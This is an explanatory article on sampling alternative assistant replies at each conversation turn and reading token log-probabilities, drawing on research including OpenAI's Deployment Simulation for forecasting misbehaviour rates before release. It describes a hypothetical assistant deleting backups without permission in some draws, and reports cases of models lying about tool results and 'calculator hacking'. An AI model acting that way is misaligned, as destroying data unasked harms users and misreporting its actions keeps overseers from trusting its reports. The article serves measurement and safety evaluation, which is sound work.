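# Sampling alternative replies at each turn of a conversation, with token log-probabilities

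## A reply as one draw from a distribution

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The large models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the network to predict enormous amounts of text. The model generates a reply one small piece at a time, and chance usually affects which piece comes next. If someone asks the same assistant the same question twice, the second answer will probably have different wording and will occasionally have different content, such as a refusal where the first answer was helpful.

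Researchers can stop a conversation just before the assistant replies, sample many replies from that point, and compare them. Where the software allows it, they also record the probability the model gave each token. They do this to find out which replies were likely at that point, and how likely. An ordinary transcript can't show this because it contains only one reply per turn.

### The loop that writes a reply

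*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one word at random in proportion to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends the word and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17, with little left for other words. The software repeats these steps until it draws a special end-of-text marker or the output reaches a maximum length, as explained in *Lec 10*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes on text generation.

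Models work in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A token's probability may therefore apply to only part of a word.

Which replies are likely also depends on the prefix, which is everything in the model's context when it begins a reply. The prefix includes the system prompt, a block of instructions that, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the assistant's software silently places ahead of whatever the user types. It also includes the earlier turns and, if the assistant can use tools, what the tools returned, such as a list of files. Once the assistant has sent a reply, that reply joins the prefix for the next turn, so a chance draw at the second turn affects which replies are likely at the third.

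Operators can also alter the next-token probabilities before each draw, usually by setting the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often. Lower values sharpen them, and near 0 the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Many systems also truncate the distribution by removing the less likely tokens before drawing.

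Always taking the most likely token gives the same response on every run, according to Columbia University's notes, although small numerical differences on large serving systems can still change which token is chosen when the probabilities are close. The model still computes probabilities for the other tokens, but the operator never sees the replies they would have led to.

### The probability of a whole reply

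The probability of a longer piece of text comes from multiplication. In the textbook example, the chance of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the chance of "all your" is 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. For a reply *y* of *T* tokens after a prefix *h*, the general formula is

$$P(y \mid h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t* and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for all the tokens of the reply before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation. The last token in the product is the end marker; without it the formula would give the chance that a reply begins this way, whatever follows. If the temperature is not 1, or the system truncates, then *p* has to be the altered probability for the product to describe the replies that users actually get.

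Because these products shrink quickly, people work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* notes that this value is 0 for a token with a probability of 1 and negative for any lower probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of a reply is the sum over its tokens. For "all the" that is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08, and raising *e* to that power gives back 0.34. Long replies make logarithms necessary, because a thousand tokens with a probability of 0.4 each multiply out to roughly 10<sup>−398</sup>, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number to hold, while their logarithms add up to about −916.

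Most exact replies are improbable, even typical ones. If a model gives each token in a 40-token reply a fairly high probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of 0.8<sup>40</sup>, or about 1 in 7,500. A reader would not have noticed if one word had come out differently. To find how likely the model was to behave a certain way, a researcher therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that amount to the same thing.

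Nobody can compute that sum in full. The reply distribution is the probability of every possible reply, given one model, one prefix and one set of sampling settings, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>200</sup> sequences of 40 tokens. In practice, you can sample replies and count how many are of each kind, since each kind appears with a frequency close to its total probability.

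### A server that is short of space

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an assistant access to the files on one of its servers. A user tells the assistant that the disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The assistant lists the folders and finds that old backups take up most of the disk. In its reply, it reports this and asks whether it may delete the backups.

A researcher later returns to the point just before that reply and draws 19 alternatives, which are unsent replies generated from the same prefix (the instructions, the user's request and the folder listing). With the sent reply, this makes 20 draws. Each is worded differently, but they fall into three reply types, which are groups of replies that mean or do the same thing.

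| Reply type | What the assistant does | Draws out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Names the backups and asks for permission to delete them | 13 (the sent reply and 12 alternatives) | 65% |
| Delete at once | Issues the delete command without asking | 5 | 25% |
| Decline | Says that it will not remove the files | 2 | 10% |

The shares are rough estimates, since another 20 draws could easily contain three immediate deletions, or eight. If the model were in exactly this position on a thousand servers, the estimated 25% means that around 250 of them would lose their backups without anyone being asked. Someone who had only the sent reply would have missed this risk and said that the assistant checks before it destroys data, which was true of this conversation and of the most common type of reply.

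A single draw can also make an assistant seem more reckless than it is. If the draw had been one of the five deletions, a reviewer reading the log might reasonably have called for the assistant's withdrawal, even though the model, the prefix and the settings would have been the same.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript keeps the token the software drew at each step but not the probabilities it drew from, so a token with a probability of 0.99 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.02. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on text adventures that run on language models, treats text generation as a very wide tree that most applications hide. It describes a player who can rewind and try again but only ever sees the current branch.

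Seeing the alternative replies can change how one interprets the visible one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a game of 20 questions in which the assistant is supposed to think of an object and the user has to guess it. When the user gives up, the assistant names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits them just as well. The paper concludes that the assistant never settled on an object and instead generated each answer to be consistent with what came before, although a single transcript would suggest that it had the object in mind from the start.

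They add, however, that the assistant could write down the object at the start in a monologue hidden from the user. The object would then be part of the prefix, and the regenerated replies should agree. So a researcher has to know everything in the prefix, including hidden text, before drawing conclusions from the spread of replies.

A reply distribution also describes a model in only one situation. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made this point in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before developers routinely trained such systems to act as assistants. They wrote that GPT-3's output after a prompt is a distribution over "the ways *any person* could continue that prompt", including ways its user never intended. When they gave it the words "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the most common failure was another sentence in French.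 Adding a line break after the sentence or asking for a translation of "this French sentence" makes a translation more likely, but neither rules out more French. Small edits to a prefix can change the distribution a lot. In the server example, one more line of instructions about backups might turn five deletions in 20 into none, or into 15, and there is no way to tell which from the original 20 draws.

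### Branching text and Loom

Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of treating text as a series of predictions to work around 1950 by Claude Shannon and by the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge. GPT-3 made the continuations good enough for a person to want to read several. In *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell proposed thinking of such models as "multiverse generators". They started from the loop described above. Because the draw is random, running the loop several times on one input gives continuations that diverge. A writer can keep them all and continue each in turn, producing a branching tree instead of a single story.

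They distinguished two reasons why branches differ. In the first, the situation is settled but events can still unfold in more than one way. In the second, the text leaves the situation unclear, and branches resolve it differently. Both could explain the differences in the server example. The prefix doesn't specify whether the backups are the only copies, so some replies may assume they are and others may assume they aren't. A researcher who sees five deletions should ask whether the model was prone to delete or the prefix was vague, because a clearer prefix would fix only the second problem.

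The paper also reports on a writing tool that Reynolds and McDonell had built and tried out with five users. It does not name the tool, but a 2024 repost introduces the paper as the theory behind Loom, a program whose code is public. In *loom*, socketteer describes the program as an experimental tree-based writing interface for GPT-3. The user can generate any number of continuations from any point in a text and save the whole tree to a file. The user can also step through counterfactual tokens, which the model might have produced at a given position but did not.

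Loom kept the branches that other interfaces threw away, and in that respect it is a direct forerunner of the research method. But its users were writing fiction, so they looked for good branches and dropped the rest. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* puts the quality of GPT-3's output at about one good continuation in 20, with the other 19 ranging down to atrocious. Discarding those 19 makes sense for a novelist but would invalidate a researcher's measurement, because the shares in the server example are meaningful only if every draw is counted, including the dull and broken ones.

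Researchers have since used the same operation to study how models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object that most research on these chains examines only a single one, although the model defines a distribution over many. They accept that nobody can specify the full distribution, so they cut the chain at a chosen point and resample only what follows. By September 2026, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* described this method as the standard counterfactual tool for interpreting chains of thought.

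## Collecting alternative replies at each turn

Macar and colleagues cut a chain of thought at a chosen point and resample the rest, and the same method works for conversations. The natural place to cut is just before an assistant reply, when the prefix is complete and the model has not yet generated anything. In a live conversation, the researcher does the following at every assistant turn:

1. Freeze the prefix by saving an exact copy of everything in the model's context.
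2. Draw *K* replies from that copy, each in a separate request to the same model with the same sampling settings.
3. Pick one of the *K* at random, before reading any of them, and send it.
4. Store the other *K* − 1 as alternatives, together with the prefix, the model version, the temperature and any truncation settings.
5. Continue the conversation from the sent reply until the assistant's next turn, then start again.

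For a finished conversation, the researcher only needs to sample the alternatives at each turn, because the sent replies already exist. This works only if the same model version is still running and the researcher can recover the whole prefix, including the system prompt, which ordinary chat logs often leave out.

The requests have to be separate so that no reply can influence another. Some services accept a random seed, a number that makes a draw repeatable. Reusing one seed for all *K* requests could return the same reply *K* times. The researcher also has to keep failed draws, such as replies that break off at the length limit or contain a garbled command.

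### Holding the conditions constant

The system prompt has to match exactly, including anything the software fills in automatically, such as the date or notes about the user from earlier chats. The model has to match too. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its public name, and a sample collected partly before and partly after an update mixes two reply distributions.

Hidden reasoning needs different treatment because the model generates it as part of the current turn. The researcher should let the model reason afresh for each alternative. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit and wanted to read the probability of each one. They switched reasoning off for this measurement because a model's reasoning may already have determined the digit, so the probabilities after it describe the choice given that reasoning.

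In the server example, suppose the saved reasoning concludes that the backups are safe to remove. Alternatives sampled after that reasoning might nearly all delete the backups, and the researcher would report a rate close to 100% instead of 25%. A researcher might deliberately keep the reasoning fixed to measure how strongly it determines the action, but that is a different measurement. Reasoning from earlier turns is part of the prefix if the software leaves it in the context, which varies between products.

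Tools cause the most practical trouble. If the assistant deletes the backups on the real server in the first alternative, it may list the folders again in the second and find nothing to delete. Each draw therefore needs its own copy of the server, restored to its state just before the reply. If the server can't be copied, the researcher can record the assistant's first command without running it. This shows whether the assistant would delete the backups straight away, but not what it would do after seeing the command's result.

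### When the sent reply counts as a draw

The table for the server example includes the sent reply as one of the 20 draws. This is valid only if the reply's content did not affect whether it was sent or whether the researcher chose to study the conversation.

Some systems generate several candidate replies and send the one that scores best on an automatic check. Suppose the company's software drew four candidates and sent an immediate deletion only when all four were deletions. If each draw had a 25% chance of being a deletion, the software would send one in 0.25<sup>4</sup> of cases, or 1 in 256. The company's customers would care about the 1 in 256, but someone comparing models would want the 25%, so a report needs to say which rate it gives.

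Users select replies as well. A user who is tired of being asked for permission might press "regenerate" until the assistant does something else. Only an immediate deletion or a refusal ends this process, so the reply left in the log is an immediate deletion with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or about 71%, even though the model's reply distribution at that prefix has not changed.

The researcher's choice of conversation matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a company investigates a conversation because the assistant wiped a disk, the sent reply is certain to be a bad one. If all 19 alternatives are harmless, counting the sent reply gives a rate of 5%, while counting only the alternatives gives 0 in 19. The second figure is the fair one, although the true rate could still be several per cent.

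Researchers can also select replies on purpose. Macar and colleagues steer a model's reasoning by resampling until a continuation has the property they want, then continuing from there. The model still writes the text itself, unlike when a researcher pastes in a sentence. In their decision-making tasks, pasted edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. Researchers can use a conversation steered this way to study what tends to follow a certain kind of reply, but not to estimate how often the model gives that kind of reply.

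### One path or the whole tree

The procedure branches only from the conversation that was sent, so ten turns with *K* = 20 take 200 replies. Following every alternative would take 20 replies at the first turn, 400 at the second and 20<sup>10</sup>, about 10 trillion, at the tenth. Even two branches per turn lead to 1,024 conversations after ten turns. *Conversation Forests* (2025), a paper on training models for medical interviews with branching dialogues, reports the same exponential growth and its heavy demand on resources.

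The cheap design describes each turn given the path taken so far. If *B*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for some behaviour at turn *t*, its probability over all conversations that could have occurred is

$$P(B_t) = \sum_{h} P(h)\,P(B_t \mid h)$$

where the sum runs over every prefix *h* that could have arisen by that turn. The 20 replies at turn *t* estimate *P*(*B*<sub>*t*</sub> | *h*) for one prefix only. In the server example, the assistant asked for permission, so every alternative at the next turn follows a polite question and the user's answer to it. None of them can show whether an assistant that had just deleted the backups unasked would admit it.

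How much this matters depends on how strongly early replies affect later ones, and the evidence is mixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares giving a model all its instructions at once with giving them piece by piece over several turns. When the instructions came piece by piece, models attempted answers too early and made assumptions about details the user had not yet specified. Later attempts could build on these earlier ones, and the final answers were longer and less often correct. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) cites an average 39% drop in performance and the conclusion that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

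In real conversations the dependence looks weaker. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often did about as well with a shortened history as with the full one, partly because many follow-up questions contained enough information to be answered on their own. In multi-turn maths problems, removing the assistant's earlier replies recovered some of the lost performance. But this comparison used an AI judge to rate quality, and two sets of replies can have the same average quality but differ in how often they contain something rare and harmful.

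A researcher who cares about whole conversations can instead use the same 200 replies for 20 separate ten-turn conversations. Each conversation is then a sample from the distribution over complete conversations, but each prefix after the first usually has only one reply. A compromise is to continue only the worrying alternatives, such as the five deletions, for another turn or two.

Both of these designs need a stand-in for the user, because the real user's next message responded to the reply they saw. "Yes, go ahead", for example, makes no sense after a refusal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) takes the first message from each real conversation and has a second language model write the user's later messages. The simulated conversations diverge from the recorded ones because the assistant's replies differ, and they may last a different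 number of turns. Models that simulate users this way sometimes repeat their previous message, so the software detects repeats and resamples them at a higher temperature. Any rate measured on such conversations depends partly on how realistic the simulated user is.

### Why a list of answers is not a sample

Another way to collect alternatives, which may seem simpler, is to ask the model for 20 different replies in a single request. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces a prompt for this method, called Verbalized Sampling. The prompt asks for a given number of responses, each with an estimated probability, and tells the model to sample them randomly from "the full distribution". The output looks much like *K* draws with their probabilities.

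Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compare the two approaches. With separate requests, every reply comes from the same distribution:

$$y^{(i)} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h)$$

In a list, each reply also depends on the ones before it:

$$y^{(i)} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h', y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(i-1)})$$

Here *h*′ is the prefix with the request for a list added. The model is therefore answering a different request, and its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

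They tested both approaches on school maths problems with several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct word sequences within a set of solutions rose from 44.5% with separate requests to 73.1% with a list, while accuracy barely changed (91% and 90%). Some of the increase may come from the measure, since the lists contained fewer usable solutions and smaller sets have less room for repetition. But when the researchers asked for one new solution at a time and showed the model its previous ones, the sets were as large as with separate requests and the share was still 63.4%.

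This extra variety is useful to a teacher who wants several ways to solve a problem, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how varied the model's replies normally are. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for random digits and showed it all its previous picks, it also tended to avoid recent digits. This does not happen with separate requests.

Replies sampled in separate calls can follow a very different distribution from replies listed in one call. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. When asked to describe the distribution in one call, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such tasks, the total variation distance from the requested distribution (0 is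 a perfect match and 1 is no overlap) averaged 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for lists of examples.

Jang and colleagues study language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, so they regard the separate calls as the failure. They got closer to real survey results by asking for a description of public opinion (a distance of 0.22) than by pooling the answers of simulated people (0.46). But for a researcher who wants to know what an assistant does, the separate calls are the correct measurement. If 200 users had sent GPT-4o that request, all of them would probably have received A, however well the model could describe a 70/30 split.

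A model can also describe the same distribution consistently without acting on it. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. As they repeated the request, each model's most probable airports settled quickly. They chose written-out distributions partly because repeatedly drawing single choices was not feasible at their scale. This shows that the descriptions are stable, but not that separate draws would match them.

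An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows why this matters. They told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 independent calls, the models strongly favoured some servers. An attacker who learned the pattern and attacked the least inspected server would succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against a uniformly random patrol. Strong models could explain that equal probabilities were best, so asking them to describe their policy would not have revealed the weakness.

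Before sampling starts, a list may suggest reply types that the researcher had not thought to look for. The researcher still needs separate draws to estimate how often the assistant gives each type.

### Deployment Simulation

A company about to release a model wants to know how often it will misbehave across everything users ask of it. For that, it makes more sense to draw one reply from each of a great many prefixes than to draw 20 from one conversation, which can't give the overall rate. OpenAI published a method of this kind, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. How best to divide a fixed number of samples between more prefixes and more draws per prefix is a separate question.

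Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from conversations that users had with an earlier model. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

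Every prefix has an elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a specified behaviour. The rate from the simulation estimates the average of these probabilities over all the prefixes, but one draw per prefix isn't enough to show how they vary. A rate of 100 in 100,000 could mean that one prefix in a thousand always triggers the behaviour, or that every prefix triggers it one time in a thousand. Only the first would point to a specific kind of request that the company could look into.

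The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not apply to those.

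Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour tracked, eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tool results, and claiming to be working on something in the background.

#### How well the forecasts did

The researchers first compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports when it releases models. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. All were in categories of disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts covers nothing else. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes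 included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Extremist content accounts for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed. The test recorded an unsafe rate of 0.0% for every model, so it predicted no change each time. The real rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half, and then rose more than fivefold. It never exceeded 5 in 100,000 replies, but a representative sample with hundreds of thousands of prefixes could still detect the changes.

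The predicted rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A much simpler forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer to the real rate than this forecast did in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and a statistical test found no evidence that it was more accurate (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to how similar GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were in many categories. They also suspect that the simulation has a constant bias, which would reduce its accuracy most where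 the real rates barely changed.

They emphasise that the simulation beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the simple forecast uses the old rate, which is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A company also doesn't know before a release which rates will change. The simulation won in only three of the other nine categories.

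The team registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20. By then the model had been public for weeks, though nobody on the team had looked at the real outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better. The corrected simulation still beat Challenging Prompts on GPT-5.4's rates (*p* = 0.047), but the paper says this result should not count as confirmatory.

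#### Where the errors came from

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

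To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the prefixes were right, so any difference from the real rate had to come mainly from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. To isolate the effect of the wrong prefixes, they then compared these replies with ones that GPT-5.4 had generated, using the same software, from GPT-5.2's conversations.

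The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem it has since fixed. Small mismatches in the set-up can therefore cause larger errors than using another model's conversations, which is a good reason to store every setting along with the replies.

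Tools make an exact match much harder. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands in one task, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' output. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

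They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated version of each continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. However, a judging model can miss differences that still affect how the tested model behaves.

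Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates. One likely reason is that the prefixes already come from every stage of real conversations, so the sample includes late turns, but with the older model's replies in them. The finding suggests that one turn is enough to estimate average rates for these behaviours, but it doesn't rule out long chains in which an unusual reply from the new model leads to a worse one later.

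#### What real prefixes add

Using real conversations also reduces the chance that the model recognises a test and behaves differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests.

The simulation can also find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that release. This was a retrospective check on a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones. According to OpenAI, the method's limit in these experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages.

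### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's private conversations, so the OpenAI team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

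The forecasts were worse but still informative. On average they were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate this behaviour.

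Outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model was less sure than it claimed.

WildChat was least accurate for the six categories of behaviour involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting, so they contain little that resembles an assistant managing files on a server. An outside researcher estimating how often assistants delete backups would need a different set of prefixes.

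Companies don't share their users' conversations with each other, but public prefixes allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For these models, the ranking based on GPT-5.4's flags agreed with the Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or just because both scores mostly reflect common failures such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

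## Recording and reading token log-probabilities

Counting alternatives shows how often each reply type comes up, but 20 draws will usually miss a reply that the model gives once in a thousand times. Log-probabilities can reveal some of what the draws miss. The software already computes the probabilities before drawing each token, so recording some of them takes almost no extra work.

### What the record contains

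At each position in a reply, the software typically stores the chosen token and its log-probability. It can also store the most likely rivals, which are other tokens that could have come next. Suppose the assistant in the server example had sent the short reply "Delete the old backups?" The record might look like this:

| Position | Chosen token | Probability | Log-probability | Top rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
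| 1 | Delete | 0.90 | −0.11 | Should (0.06), May (0.02) |
| 2 | the | 0.50 | −0.69 | these (0.30), all (0.12) |
| 3 | old | 0.80 | −0.22 | three (0.10), large (0.04) |
| 4 | backups | 0.95 | −0.05 | back (0.02), files (0.01) |
| 5 | ? | 0.70 | −0.36 | now (0.15), first (0.08) |
| 6 | end marker | 0.99 | −0.01 | They (0.004), I (0.002) |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.237, so the model would produce exactly this reply in about one in four attempts. The log-probabilities add up to −1.44, and their mean is −0.24.

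The model was least certain at the second position, but "these" would have served the user as well as "the". Many low log-probabilities come from choices of wording like this one, so a reader has to look at the alternative tokens before concluding that the model was unsure what to do. An alternative's probability also applies only to that token, not to the text that would have followed it. To see that text, the researcher has to replace the chosen token with the alternative and let the model continue from there.

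A single token position is sometimes enough to measure how often a model gives each type of reply. If the researcher asks for a one-word answer, "delete" or "ask", the probabilities of those two words at the first position give the rate of each answer with no sampling error. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities of random digits this way. The method rarely works for free text, because a reply that begins with "I" could go on to promise to delete something or refuse to.

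### Scoring a whole reply

A 300-token reply with the same mean of −0.24 has a sum of −72 and a probability near 10<sup>−31</sup>, only because it has 50 times as many tokens. We can therefore learn little from the probability of one exact wording by itself.

Differences between sums are more useful, provided that the model, prefix and settings are the same. If one reply has a sum of −72 and another −75, the first wording is *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times as likely as the second. Researchers can also use these sums to give branches exact weights or to adjust a sample from one temperature to another.

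To compare replies of different lengths, researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. This is called length normalisation:

$$\bar{\ell}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})$$

For the example, the result is −0.24, and *e*<sup>−0.24</sup> is about 0.79, the geometric mean of the six token probabilities. This number is easy to compare across replies, but it is not the probability of any reply, so its sum over several wordings has no meaning.

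Padding can also raise a reply's mean log-probability. If a stock offer of further help adds 20 tokens, each with probability 0.99, to the six-token reply, the probability of the exact wording falls from 0.237 to 0.194, but the mean log-probability rises from −0.24 to −0.06.

Averaging can also hide an important choice. Suppose the assistant writes 100 tokens, of which 99 had a probability of 0.99 and one, the start of a delete command, had a probability of 0.05. The mean log-probability is −0.04, which suggests high confidence, although the model would start the delete command at that point only about once in 20 samples. Recording every token's log-probability and checking the lowest values helps reveal such choices.

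Benchmarks that score answers by their log-probabilities face the same problem with length. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared two formats for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. In one format, the model sees only the question, and the software scores the full text of each possible answer. In the other, the model also sees the options with letters beside them, and the software scores only the letter. Mixtral-8x7B got 56.7% right in the first format and 81.3% in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Length can't explain all of these differences, because the formats also vary in whether the model sees the options. A score based on log-probabilities means little unless the report states exactly which text the researchers scored and how they normalised the scores.

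### Values before and after the sampling settings

A log-probability can be raw, meaning it is computed from the model's original probabilities, or processed, meaning it is computed after temperature and truncation are applied. Suppose three tokens have raw probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The second token's raw log-probability is −1.61, and its processed log-probability is −2.60.

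Truncation can make the gap infinite. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level. With a level of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, it would keep the first two tokens and drop the third. A raw record would still show a probability of 0.1 for the third token, although no user could receive it.

Researchers need processed values to work out what users receive, and raw values to compare models independently of their settings. Documentation doesn't always make clear which kind a service returns. Researchers can find out by requesting the same position at two temperatures. If the values barely change, they are raw.

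This test assumes that the service applies the temperature it accepts. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor suspected, without proof, that OpenAI's system accepted temperature and top-p settings for some GPT-5 models but ignored them and kept top-p at 0.98. If that was right, the raw values would cover some tokens that the service never draws.

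### Rivals outside the list

Services return log-probabilities for only a few candidate tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model), gives a maximum of 20 per position and says that fewer may be returned. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the same maximum. It also notes that the chosen token may differ from the top candidate, so a program that saves the first entry in each list may save probabilities for tokens the model didn't choose.

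The list still limits how probable the missing tokens can be. If its five tokens have probabilities of 0.62, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, all the other tokens together have 0.03, and none of them can exceed 0.02. But a dangerous action may have several possible first tokens. A delete command could begin with "rm", "sudo" or "find", and each might be too unlikely to make the list even if their combined probability is high enough to matter.

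Some services provide another way to measure a missing token. OpenAI lets users add a bias to a token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. At a temperature of 1 and without truncation, a bias of *b* changes the token's probability from *p* to

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

The researcher can then draw many one-token replies and count how often the token appears. If it appears in half of the draws with a bias of 5, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>5</sup>), or about 0.007. OpenAI warns that the exact effect of a bias varies between models, so it makes sense to test the method first on a token whose probability is already known.

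### Different tokens and different runs

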